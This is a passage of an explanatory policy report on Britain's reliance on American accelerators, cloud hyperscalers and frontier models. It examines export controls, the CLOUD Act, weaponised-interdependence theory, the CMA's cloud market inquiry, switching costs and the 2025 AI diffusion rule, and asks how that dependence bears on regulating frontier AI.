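# Britain's Dependence on American Compute, Chips and Cloud Providers, and What It Means for Regulating Frontier AI

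## What Britain depends on, and how dependence can become leverage

Companies train AI models by performing an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, and they perform more each time someone uses the finished model. Compute is the processing capacity used for both. Britain has strong universities, many AI start-ups and the London headquarters of Google DeepMind, one of the few frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general-purpose models). But Google DeepMind has an American parent company, and British organisations also get most of their AI chips, cloud services and advanced models from American suppliers.

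This dependence matters for regulation because a British law on frontier AI would mostly bind the companies that supply Britain, or their close partners. Labour promised such a law in 2024 and had not introduced it by December 2026. One possible explanation is that ministers fear losing access or investment. To judge that explanation, we need to know what Britain could lose, who could take it away, and when the prospect of losing it would be bad enough to change a government's mind.

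Some dependence is unavoidable. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, argue that almost no country could supply the whole chain for itself, from minerals and energy to chips, networks, models and skilled people. They class Britain as a "stack builder", strong in several layers but not across the system, and computing hardware is not among its strengths. (Their two think tanks, Brookings and CEPS, count Amazon, Google and Microsoft among their donors.)

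### The layers of supply

Accelerators, the chips built for AI calculations, are at the bottom of the chain. The American company Nvidia designs most of them and contracts out their manufacture, mainly to Taiwan. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, surveyed the data centres of nine large cloud companies and found that most of the accelerators there were Nvidia's and the vast majority came from Taiwan. A buyer therefore depends on both an American designer and Taiwanese factories.

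A chip embargo would do its damage gradually, as new orders failed to arrive, because accelerators already installed in Britain would keep working. Hawkins and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a frontier model doubles about every six months. At that rate, the requirement would grow sixteenfold during two years without deliveries, and a country trying to train such models would soon be unable to compete. Britain mostly runs models that others have trained, so it would first face a shortage and rising prices.

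The chips run in data centres, which supply power, cooling and network connections. Britain has plenty of these, but a small number of global groups own or control almost all of them, according to *Mapping the UK's data centres build-out* (2026), from the trade-policy research centre CITP. About two-thirds of the sites are colocation facilities, where a landlord provides the building and customers install their own machines. A foreign landlord poses fairly little danger, because the building cannot be moved and the British state controls planning permission and the police.

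Most customers rent computing over the internet from a cloud provider. The biggest providers, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google. A provider runs its machines through a "control plane", the management software that controls who can use which server. Amro Awad, an engineer at Oxford, told MPs in July 2026 that servers in Britain could become unusable if the foreign companies operating this software, or their governments, restricted access (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament*, 2026).

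A cut-off from American cloud services would take minutes. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) describes how a fault at one Amazon data centre in Virginia on 7 December 2021 froze banking apps, halted warehouses and blanked security cameras across the eastern United States. The outage was short and accidental, and the article considers a complete and lasting loss of cloud access very unlikely, but the outage shows how little warning users would get. The British state is exposed too. Its intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5 reportedly keep secrets on Amazon's platform, as Lehdonvirta noted in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*.

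Models form the next layer. A frontier developer usually keeps its best model on servers it owns or rents and sells access to it over the internet, so it can stop serving a country the same day. In the summer of 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models temporarily. If one developer withdraws, its customers can switch to a rival with some trouble and a small loss of quality. If Washington ordered every American developer to withdraw, they would have far fewer alternatives. Models that anyone may download are the exception, because nobody can recall a copy already on a British server, though its owner still needs chips to run it.

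The last layer of dependence is investment. American companies have promised much of the money for Britain's planned data centres, and CITP puts the announced capacity at several times what operates today. If the investors withdrew, existing services would keep running, and the economy would feel the effect only years later, when the planned capacity was missing. Ministers would face political trouble sooner because they would have to explain why projects they had announced were not going ahead.

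Talk of a "kill switch" can obscure these differences in speed. Losing cloud services or models would hurt Britain within the hour, but cutting them off completely would also damage American suppliers' sales and reputation more than a cut-off at any other layer. Chips and capital allow for quieter measures, such as delaying a licence or pausing a project.

### Three meanings of control

Governments often respond to worries about dependence by building data centres at home, but whether that helps depends on what they mean by control. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three levels of control: how much AI compute is located on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that sold the chips inside. A data centre in Wales that an American hyperscaler runs on Nvidia accelerators is British by location but American by provider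 and chip vendor. The vendor, in turn, relies on a Taiwanese factory to make the chips.

A data centre located in Britain is subject to British courts and regulators and keeps data physically near its users. The provider's nationality determines which foreign government can give the operator orders. The chip vendor's nationality matters when the operator needs to expand or replace the machines. A country can therefore host data centres and still depend heavily on foreign providers and chip vendors.

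The survey covered 225 cloud regions, meaning clusters of linked data centres, and found accelerators in 132 of them, across 33 countries. ITPro reports that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had accelerators run by a domestic provider. Britain's absence from that list should be treated with some caution, because the survey covered only nine companies, of which three were American, three Chinese and three from continental Europe (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). Britain could not have qualified, whatever its own smaller providers were doing, and the researchers say that such local firms may contribute a good deal.

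A separate estimate by Oxford Martin School researchers shows a similar pattern for Britain, which they reckon hosts about 4% of the world's AI compute and has sovereign control of about 0.1%. The second figure depends heavily on the definition of "sovereign", which is disputed, but no plausible definition would close the forty-to-one gap.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) gathered public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment value, and for 56% of the value of projects described as having AI uses. The large sites are therefore disproportionately American-operated. The figures are rough because the team used investment as a stand-in for computing power, stopped collecting data in 2024, and could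 not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total value. They conclude that building data centres locally does not guarantee sovereignty when a foreign company runs them, a modest claim that seems safe.

The hyperscalers and Nvidia now sell products labelled as sovereign, often with local data storage or local staff. Some of these give customers more operational control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that they often leave customers dependent in a different way. CIO Dive's summary of the study gives the example of OpenAI, whose offer may widen local access to its models without giving the buyer more control of the underlying systems.

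### How American law reaches into Britain

International law allows both Britain and the United States to regulate an American-run data centre in Britain. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens within its borders, so Parliament can legislate for the site and for anyone doing business from it. Under the nationality principle, a state may also regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, so Congress can legislate for the site's American operator. Richardson and colleagues point out that whether a state can exercise this authority in practice depends on its enforcement power, how far the company cooperates and any agreement between the two governments. American companies, though, have staff, assets and shareholders in the United States, and they seldom defy a lawful order from Washington.

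Export controls, the most direct instrument, require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreigners. American rules still apply to an item after it has left the country, and they also cover some foreign-made products that rely on American technology or software. Washington can therefore restrict the sale of a chip that was made in Taiwan and never passed through the United States. In the Anthropic suspension, the same body of law affected access to a model.

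Sanctions target people and organisations rather than products. They forbid American companies to deal with a named target, and secondary sanctions also penalise foreigners who continue to do so. When Donald Trump reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties fell on foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States. British politicians more often cite a smaller case. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat technology spokesman in the Lords, writes that Microsoft shut down the email of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor after an American executive order. His account appears in the foreword to *Tech Giants and Giant Slayers* (2026), a report by the British campaign group Open Rights Group. According to Westminster Brief's *Technology Sovereignty*, an MP raised the same case in a Commons debate and proposed defining sovereign technology as technology that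 a foreign power could not switch off.

The CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control in answer to a valid order, wherever the data are stored. It does not include a power to disconnect customers, though people sometimes think it does. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets the American government compel American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Both laws can still apply to British records stored in a British data centre if the provider is American. Customers may not know where their records go. Clement-Jones reports that Scottish police found their data flowing through Microsoft servers in over a hundred countries because of how the company distributes its round-the-clock technical support.

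A government considering a new AI law has more to fear from export controls and sanctions than from the CLOUD Act. The power to read data might help Washington learn what British officials are planning, but it cannot by itself make them stop.

### Weaponised interdependence and its critics

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out a theory of how ordinary commercial links become instruments of pressure. It observes that global networks tend to grow unevenly. New users join the network that already has the most users, large providers have lower costs, and traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. Businesses build those hubs for efficiency, but a state with authority over them can use them for its own ends.

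Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can turn others' dependence on a network hub into leverage. The "panopticon effect" is the ability to gather information from what flows through the hub, and the "chokepoint effect" is the ability to cut others off from it. The CLOUD Act is an example of the first, while export controls and sanctions are examples of the second. To use either, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to give the orders. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks around the world send payment instructions. Together, the United States and its European allies could monitor it and exclude countries from it.

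For the internet, by contrast, Farrell and Newman judged in 2019 that the United States could collect enormous amounts of information from its technology companies but had no institution through which it could demand that they shut other states out of their services. Successive administrations had also thought that open networks suited American interests better. Farrell and Newman's judgement is now partly out of date for AI, since export-control law has proved capable of interrupting access to a model. But it is still a reason not to assume that a government can do whatever its companies' market position seems to allow.

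Lehdonvirta and colleagues adapt the theory to cloud computing. The hubs of the undersea cable network were places, and Britain had some of them, such as the landing points in Cornwall. In cloud computing the hubs are companies, and the state where they are headquartered has power over them, which leaves Britain worse off. They also find that host countries keep some choice. Their statistical comparison of American and Chinese cloud sites as of October 2023 shows that countries with a history of military disputes with one of the two powers were markedly less likely to host its providers, even after controlling for trade. The researchers interpret this as a sign that governments avoid hubs they distrust. They add that the hyperscalers are not simply tools of their home governments and have commercial reasons to resist being pushed into blocs.

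Britain probably can't take much comfort from that, because the choice in the study is between American and Chinese hubs, and a close American ally could not credibly threaten to move its public services to Chinese ones.

Drezner (2020) makes a more general criticism in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, the introduction to a volume of responses to the theory. He complains that commentators now call almost anything a weapon. He also distinguishes between attempting coercion and succeeding at it. A state that controls a hub needs no partners and loses less by acting, so it will try coercion more often, and against allies as well as enemies. Whether the target gives way still depends on the same conditions as before, such as a clear demand. When he wrote, American financial sanctions had won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela, but the secondary sanctions had worked on America's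 European allies, which is the result most relevant to Britain.

Under the same theory, each use of this leverage also weakens it somewhat. Countries that have it used against them, or fear that it will be, look for other suppliers, and European allies are among those best placed to build alternatives.

### A simple bargaining test

The argument so far shows that Britain could be hurt, which is not enough to show that it would be deterred. A simple test helps. Let V be the value to Britain of a proposed regulation, L the loss from being cut off, and p the probability that regulating would bring the cut-off about. The threat deters a government that weighs expected costs and benefits only if

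p × L > V.

The second half of the test is whether the sender would gain more than it would lose by carrying out the threat, since otherwise the threat isn't credible. If ministers can see that the sender would lose by acting, they should put p close to zero, and then even a very large L gives the sender little leverage.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a British law on frontier AI would prevent £2 billion of harm, and that losing all American cloud services and models would cost Britain £30 billion. The threat of a cut-off would then deter the government if it put the probability of one above 2/30, or about 7%. At 10%, the expected loss is £3 billion and the government drops the law. But suppose also that a cut-off would cost the American side £8 billion, in lost British sales and in customers elsewhere who start looking for other suppliers, while stopping the law would be worth £5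 billion to it. Carrying out the threat would leave the American side £3 billion worse off, so ministers have good reason to think it is bluffing.

Now suppose the threat is only to hold back the newest models from Britain for six months. Britain would lose £3 billion. The American side would lose £0.5 billion and gain £1 billion, a smaller gain than before because a mild penalty is less likely to make Britain yield. The threat is therefore credible, but it deters ministers only if they think the chance of it happening is above two in three. On these figures, real leverage would come from a threat somewhere between the two, since the large one is hard to believe and Britain could bear the small one fairly easily.

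The relevant probability is how much regulating raises the chance that Washington restricts access. If Washington might restrict a model for its own security reasons, that risk exists whether or not Parliament passes a law, so it is a reason to find other suppliers but not to drop a bill. Governments that threaten sanctions also do not always calculate well. Drezner notes that the first Trump administration nearly bankrupted the Russian aluminium company Rusal and the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE without foreseeing or intending either result. A cautious minister may therefore give some weight to a threat that Washington would be foolish to carry out. The value of preventing a rare catastrophe is also very hard to estimate in pounds, so two ministers who agree on p and L can still disagree about whether to regulate.

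Policy can also change these quantities. Spare capacity and alternative suppliers reduce L. If Britain is useful to the other side, that side has more to lose by acting. One MP described this idea to the Commons in March 2026, with some scepticism: if Britain led in a field such as protein folding, an American company might hesitate to switch off a service during a quarrel over Greenland (Parallel Parliament, *Technology Sovereignty*, 2026).

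### Who holds the leverage, and when restraint counts as evidence

The result of the test differs for the American government and American companies. The government can refuse a licence or impose a sanction, and a company has to obey even if it would rather keep its British customers. The company then bears most of the lost sales, so the government has less to lose from carrying out a threat than one would expect from the totals above, although companies will lobby against it. The government can also link AI to trade, tariffs or defence, where Britain has other things to lose.

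A company has fewer ways to apply pressure than the American government. It can decline to launch a product in Britain, pause a data centre or stop giving government testers early access to its models, which it provides voluntarily. The company bears any losses from these steps itself, and a rival may take the business. Its interests can also differ from the American government's. A developer might dislike a British safety law but dislike an export rule that shuts it out of Britain even more. Or it might ask the American government to take up its complaint, which would make corporate and state leverage hard to tell apart.

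An explicit threat has a sender, a demand and a stated consequence, and it usually leaves a record in a letter, a speech or an official's recollection. Anticipatory restraint, which means holding back a policy because of an expected reaction, needs no message from anyone. Drezner writes that weaponised interdependence affects behaviour even where it is weak or absent. He has in mind a defensive response, in which potential targets act early to ward off threats. Giving up a policy in advance would be another response to the same fear, and it would be much harder to observe.

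A law can fail to appear for many reasons. Ministers may doubt that they know how to write it, want to attract investment for its own sake, or have run out of parliamentary time. Britain's dependence is consistent with all of these explanations, so it does not by itself show why a law was delayed. Better evidence would be a document or a witness linking the delay to fear of an American reaction, or a pattern of Britain regulating less where it was more exposed.

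Clement-Jones writes in the Open Rights Group foreword that, during talks on a technology agreement with the United States, Britain was pressed to abandon its digital services tax and weaken its Online Safety Act in return for infrastructure investment. He adds that the investment would probably have come anyway. If so, the offer gave the United States little leverage, and the pressure should have failed. But he is an opposition politician describing negotiations between two governments, and his account concerns a tax and a law on online content, so it doesn't establish what has delayed a law on frontier AI.

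## How reliance on American cloud and chips built up, and how large it is

Part of Britain's dependence on American cloud companies grew out of Cloud First, a policy on how the state buys computing that ministers adopted in 2013 and that still applies. Under it, public bodies should consider the public cloud first, where many customers share a provider's machines, and choose something else only if that won't work. Central government must follow the policy, and the Cabinet Office strongly recommends it to the rest of the public sector.

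The government's policy does not favour American suppliers. According to *Appendix K* of the cloud services inquiry by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, official guidance asks departments to use a range of vendors and to manage lock-in, which is dependence on a supplier that is expensive to leave. In practice, two buying arrangements worked against this guidance. G-Cloud, the main purchasing catalogue, lets departments buy pre-approved products without inviting competing bids, and a department already using one provider had little reason to invite them because moving would cost money. The government also used the state's combined buying power to negotiate discounts, which small departments could use too, with six American suppliers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The discounts may well have saved money, but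 smaller providers complained that they kept public spending with the firms that already had most of it.

The best-placed British alternative was UKCloud, which sold mainly to public bodies and collapsed in 2022. Former employees told the CMA that officials commonly waived or ignored procurement rules that hyperscalers could not otherwise meet, and that pay-per-use pricing let customers add services without a tender. The former employees were not neutral, and the CMA did not include public procurement among the features it found were harming competition. Even without these practices, UKCloud would have struggled against rivals whose size gave them lower average costs.

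British cloud providers remain fragile. In June 2026 administrators took charge of part of Six Degrees, a cloud company with government and healthcare customers, after five years of falling revenue. Claranet, a London-based group, bought the trading businesses the same day, according to The Digital Sovereignty Brief (2026), a newsletter. A government department that avoids American providers because they might be ordered to stop serving it may therefore end up with a supplier more likely to go bankrupt.

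### Companies sold and a supercomputer delayed

Foreign companies also bought two of Britain's best-known technology companies. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the Japanese investor SoftBank bought the Cambridge chip designer Arm for about £24 billion in 2016.

DeepMind's sale bears more directly on Britain's position today than Arm's, because it put the country's strongest AI laboratory under an American parent. An independent DeepMind might still have relied on American suppliers, since training frontier models requires huge amounts of compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic both turned to American cloud companies for it. Arm's sale did not by itself make Britain depend on the United States. Arm mostly licenses designs to other companies, so British ownership would not have given the country a supply of accelerators. Nvidia agreed to buy Arm in 2020 but gave up in 2022, after competition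 authorities in Britain, the United States and the European Union raised objections.

In *Code Dependency*, Shearer and Davies (2026) doubt that a new generation of national champions would turn out differently. They argue that these companies may also sell themselves to a large American company if their only business model is to grow as large as possible. They think a company's structure and incentives matter more than its owner's nationality. That may be right about who benefits from AI, but nationality matters a great deal for which government can order a company to stop supplying Britain.

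The state was slow to build large computers of its own. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of an £800 million exascale computer, one that can perform a billion billion calculations a second. Labour shelved it in August 2024, together with £500 million for AI research computing, saying that the previous government had promised the money without budgeting for it. Labour revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. The delay held up British researchers, but it probably made little difference to dependence on American chips, since nearly all the companies that make processors for such machines are American.

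### The cloud market

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), which ended in July, gives the fullest measurement of the cloud market. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. Spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020, which implies a 2020 total of around £4 billion. The CMA divided the market into infrastructure (renting raw processing, storage and networks) and platforms (services for building and running software on that infrastructure).

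| Provider | Share of infrastructure, 2024 | Share of platforms, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon Web Services | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

The CMA published the shares as ranges, which cover the European Economic Area as well as Britain. In Britain alone, Amazon and Microsoft each receive up to 40% of customers' spending, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026).

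Shares like these are based on the providers' own revenue figures. In the 2023 study that led to the CMA's inquiry, the communications regulator Ofcom found that these figures were not fully comparable. For example, some providers counted the whole value of a contract on the day of sale, and some could not separate public cloud from private. Ofcom did not think these problems affected its finding that Amazon and Microsoft were the two largest providers.

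The platform shares understate how much customers rely on the hyperscalers, because many independent platform companies run their services on hyperscalers' infrastructure. The figures also leave out finished software such as Microsoft's office programs. They are a poor guide to AI, since the CMA found that only a small number of customers, mainly model developers, were renting infrastructure with accelerators. The CMA concluded that AI had not yet materially changed competition in the cloud, though it expected AI to matter more in future.

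The CMA found that both market leaders had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. As an illustration, it calculated that if prices were 5% too high, British customers would pay about £500 million a year extra. This is a commercial cost of dependence, which customers would pay even if the US government never interfered.

### What the regulator did about it

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's Board give priority to investigating Amazon and Microsoft for "strategic market status". Under a 2024 law, the CMA can impose tailored rules on a company with this status, such as requiring it to work better with rivals' products. The group called this the only remedy that could deal with all the problems it had found.

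In March 2026 the Board chose not to open those investigations for now, and accepted voluntary changes from the two companies instead. It also decided to investigate Microsoft's business software, partly because Microsoft had made no material progress on the licensing terms that the inquiry criticised. Kip Meek, who chaired the inquiry, told The Stack that the cloud decision was sensible and pragmatic. Simon Hansford of the British provider Civo, who used to work at UKCloud, replied that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce.

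By October 2026 AWS and Microsoft had dropped fees for customers moving their data elsewhere and had begun linking their data centres directly to rivals'. The CMA wanted them to do more, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching*, and it did not rule out a full cloud investigation. It plans another update in spring 2027.

The software case has gone further. The CMA opened it in May 2026, and *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* (Adshead, 2026) reports that 25 organisations had backed strategic market status for Microsoft by late June. The CMA proposed the designation in October, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final ruling. Microsoft objects that the proposal is too broad and treats commercial success as proof of entrenched power, according to EconoTimes'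 *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). Designation alone would not impose any rules on Microsoft, because the CMA would have to write those afterwards.

The March decision may have been an example of anticipatory restraint. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes growing doubts about the CMA's independence. The government had pressed the CMA to support growth, and its new chair, Doug Gurr, was a former Amazon executive, though he took no part in this decision. The law firm Steptoe called the cloud settlement exceptional even for a regulator that had begun to prefer deals.

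These are reasons to think that ministers' wish for investment affected the regulator's general approach, but they do not show that the CMA feared retaliation from Washington. The Board said it wanted the quickest results, and it announced the Microsoft investigation on the same day, which it would have been less likely to do if it feared retaliation. The CMA had already given Apple and Google strategic market status. On competition, at least, Britain has been willing to regulate the American companies it depends on, although more gently than its own inquiry recommended.

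British customers have also benefited from European law. Some of the voluntary changes match duties in the EU's Data Act, and both companies agreed to apply in Britain the technical standards for switching that they adopt under the Act. Once a company has built something to meet a larger market's rules, offering it in Britain costs relatively little, so Britain can sometimes benefit from a rule without having to persuade the company to follow it.

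### What the state spends, and its bargaining power

Nobody has published a reliable total for public spending on the hyperscalers. The CMA reported that public bodies bought £363 million of cloud hosting through G-Cloud in 2022–23, but that figure includes British suppliers as well as American ones and leaves out hosting bought by other routes. The whole market was then worth about £7 billion, so the figure suggests that the public sector accounted for at least 5% of cloud revenue. The CMA believes Microsoft and Amazon are the largest suppliers to the public sector, as they are in the market as a whole.

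If the true share is not far above 5%, the state is a valuable customer, but one the hyperscalers could risk disappointing. Andrew Forzani, the government's chief commercial officer, came close to conceding this before the Commons Public Accounts Committee. He said the state had tried to favour British cloud companies, but after UKCloud's failure the only workable alternatives were the hyperscalers. According to the trade publication Tech Monitor, he said the relationship was not unhealthy, but "we do not actually have as much leverage as we think we might". He was talking about bargaining over prices and terms, but a government that struggles to get a better price from a supplier may also hesitate to regulate it.

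Mike Bracken, who used to run the Government Digital Service, disagrees. He told Tech Monitor that the state could use its purchasing and lawmaking power to shape these markets but lacked the will to do so. His example is Notify, a messaging service that his team built after finding hundreds of government contracts for sending texts and emails to the public. Departments now use one government-run platform, and the telecoms companies behind it compete on price, so the state can replace a supplier without rewriting every department's systems.

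Notify is a persuasive example of good purchasing, but text message suppliers are easy to replace because they all deliver much the same thing. Cloud services differ between providers, and few companies can offer the full range. In July 2026 the Government Digital Service published a list of what it wanted from the cloud industry, including at least two fully featured cloud regions under British jurisdiction, so that a service could move between them in an emergency while remaining under British law. The Digital Sovereignty Brief expresses doubt that the hyperscalers' present British sites could meet these requirements.

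### Chips and public supercomputers

Britain's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 at a cost of about £225 million. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it around 5,448 Nvidia chips, each of which joins an accelerator to a general-purpose processor based on Arm's designs. Some of the technology began in Cambridge, where Arm is based, but Nvidia is the only supplier of the finished chip. Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, opened with accelerators from Intel, another American company.

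The government aims to increase this public research capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, provides most of the current capacity, so the target amounts to roughly 110,000 chips like the ones it uses, or fewer if they are newer and faster. Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues large AI computers, listed xAI's Colossus in Memphis as having about 200,000 chips in March 2025. Even if Britain meets its target, all its public AI computers together may be less powerful in 2030 than Colossus, a single private machine, was in 2025. They will also need American chips, because no British company makes a competitive accelerator. SoftBank bought Graphcore, a Bristol firm that had tried to make one, in 2024.

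In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's catalogue of AI supercomputers and China had about 15%, leaving about 10% for Britain and all other countries combined. Epoch AI compiles the catalogue largely from public reports and estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so it understates the capacity of companies and countries that keep their machines secret. The Oxford estimate that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI compute is compatible with these shares, and would make Britain one of the larger hosts after the United States and China. Both sources count computers by location, so they include machines in Britain that American companies control.

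### Who owns the data centres

In the most recent mapping of Britain's data centres, done for CITP, Maria Savona found 348 working sites at the end of 2025, with an electrical capacity of about 2.0 gigawatts (GW). Another 0.87 GW was under construction, and developers had announced or won permission for a further 10.88 GW. Building all of it would give Britain nearly seven times its present capacity.

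The market has 117 operators, but the ten largest groups account for about three-fifths of operating capacity. They include Amazon, American landlords such as Equinix and Digital Realty, and the Japanese company NTT, so foreign ownership is not always American. Only 16 of the sites are hyperscale, the very large kind that the biggest cloud companies use. Those companies also rent space in other companies' buildings, so a count of sites by owner doesn't measure how much of the computing is theirs.

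Savona's data come from Baxtel, a commercial directory. Totals vary with the method, and Oxford Economics identified 266 working data centres in Britain. The Greater London Authority puts London's capacity at about 1 GW in 2025, which is roughly consistent with a national total of 2 GW, since London has nearly two-thirds of Savona's sites. All these figures measure electricity or buildings, and a gigawatt may power accelerators training a model or ordinary servers storing payroll records. Savona's mapping therefore does not show how much of Britain's AI compute foreign companies control.

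Planned capacity is much less certain than what already exists. Savills (2026), the property company, considers much of the planned capacity early-stage, and OpenAI had already left Stargate UK, the best-known American-backed scheme, by April 2026. Savills also found that the share of data-centre space that was empty fell from 27% in 2016 to 8% in early 2026, and that customers increasingly reserve new space well before it is finished. If British companies suddenly had to replace an American provider, they might struggle to find space for the machines.

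### What it takes to leave a provider

Fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider in a year, according to the CMA. Some stay because they are satisfied, and customers did praise the hyperscalers' quality and innovation. But many told the regulator that the cost of moving outweighed the benefits. The same costs would largely determine how long Britain suffered after a cut-off, and so the size of L, the loss in the bargaining test.

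A government department that wants to move a public service off Microsoft's cloud first has to copy its data. Cloud companies have traditionally charged egress fees for this, which weighed most heavily on small customers and those with a lot of stored data. Under their voluntary commitments, Microsoft and Amazon now let British customers move data out free for at least 180 days, even if they are leaving only one service. Microsoft previously allowed 60 days and Amazon 90.

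The department then has to check its software licences. A service that runs on Windows Server or Microsoft's SQL Server database will usually cost more on a rival's cloud, and in most cases the department cannot take its existing licences to Amazon or Google. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged those two rivals more for its software than it charged its own cloud customers. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, estimates that these licensing practices cost the public sector about £60 million a year. EconoTimes notes that the CMA has not adopted that figure, and the Open Cloud Coalition, which cited it to the regulator, has Google as a member.

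Rewriting the service is usually harder. Each provider has its own databases, methods of passing messages between programs, and system of identity and access management, which controls what each user and program may do. Software that relies on one provider's versions will not work on another's until engineers change and retest it. The department's staff may also know only one cloud. Some tools reduce the work, such as Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs packaged programs in much the same way on any cloud. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records that the regulator asked developers for evidence about both Kubernetes and identity management in November 2026.

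AI may be making this step cheaper. Amazon and Microsoft both offer AI tools that help with a move, and the CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering work at least somewhat. These tools would help most with a planned departure. If the US government cut off American models along with cloud services, the department could lose its coding agents when it needed them.

A service that uses AI may also be tied to its chips. Programmers control Nvidia's accelerators through CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia has developed for nearly two decades. Developers usually write models in a general framework such as PyTorch, which uses Nvidia's libraries to translate each operation into instructions tuned for Nvidia's hardware. The American chipmaker AMD offers equivalent libraries, so a standard model may need only modest changes to run on AMD's accelerators. But a company that has written its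 own low-level code to gain speed must rewrite that code to switch, then tune it again and check that the results are still right. All the large cloud providers rent out Nvidia chips, so CUDA does not tie a customer to one cloud. It does make customers reluctant to leave Nvidia, which helps the company keep its position even when a rival's chip is cheaper.

The 180-day window gives a rough idea of how long a complicated move can take when the old provider cooperates. A sudden cut-off would be worse, because a department locked out of its account could not retrieve its data even if it paid the egress fees. Its recovery would depend on whether it had kept a recent copy somewhere else, along with software that could run there.

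At the midpoints of the CMA's ranges, the three hyperscalers hold about 78% of the infrastructure market. If all three stopped serving Britain, their customers would have to move at the same time, and the remaining providers would have to grow more than fourfold to take them on. Some of those providers, such as Oracle and IBM, are also American. The growth estimate is rough because it uses shares of revenue across Britain and the EEA, but it suggests many organisations would have to wait for capacity even if their software was ready to move.

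Lock-in also affects the sender's losses, the other half of the bargaining test. A provider risks less by annoying customers who can't easily leave, so mild threats are more credible. But a full cut-off would give even the most reluctant customers a reason to pay for the move.

### Which layers have substitutes

As with models, whether Britain could find a substitute for a cloud service depends on who withdrew it. The new links between the hyperscalers' data centres would help if Amazon alone stopped serving Britain, but not if the US government ordered all three hyperscalers to stop. The CMA's remedies mainly address competition among American companies, and the regulator says technological sovereignty is a matter for government. CISPE (2025), a trade body for European cloud providers, complained that the inquiry had treated the problem as a dispute between hyperscalers and largely ignored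 local firms.

Organisations can buy ordinary computing, such as website hosting or record storage, from providers outside the United States, including Civo and Claranet in Britain and OVHcloud in France. These providers offer fewer services and could not take on every customer at once, but an organisation that prepared in advance could keep its essential systems running with them. Accelerators are much harder to replace. The main alternatives to Nvidia's come from AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon, which are also American, so a buyer who switched to them would still be exposed to American law. The Chinese company Huawei makes accelerators too, but Britain has been removing Huawei equipment from its telecoms networks on security grounds and is unlikely to build its AI on the company's chips.

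Britain currently has no realistic substitute for American accelerators. It could lose access to American cloud services far more suddenly, and although substitutes exist, they would take months to adopt. If the government wanted to reduce Washington's leverage, the quickest way would be to prepare to move its essential services to other cloud providers, which doesn't require a British rival to Nvidia.

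## January to May 2025: the AI diffusion rule and Britain's place in its top tier

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, but placed few limits on Britain. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, two days before companies had to start complying, so it had little practical effect. The rule still shows in detail how the United States planned to ration AI hardware, and what it offered an ally with no substitute for American accelerators.

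Until January 2025, American suppliers could generally send accelerators to Britain without a licence. Restrictions had applied to China since October 2022 and to other countries of concern since October 2023. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, exporters would need a licence to send an advanced accelerator anywhere in the world unless an exemption applied. The requirement also covered Nvidia accelerators shipped straight from Taiwan. Britain's privileged status was therefore an exemption from a requirement that the rule itself introduced.

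The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, was mainly worried about China. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in other countries to buy chips they couldn't buy at home. Officials also feared that advanced models would help hostile states and terrorists with cyberattacks and weapons. But the bureau wanted American companies to keep their lead in AI, and accepted that they might need to build large clusters of chips abroad to do so.

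### Three groups of countries

The top group consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union. It is commonly called Tier 1, as in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The bureau gave two criteria for membership. The government had to have measures to keep advanced technology out of the wrong hands, and the country had to be one where firms would use advanced AI in ways that served security and foreign-policy interests shared with the United States.

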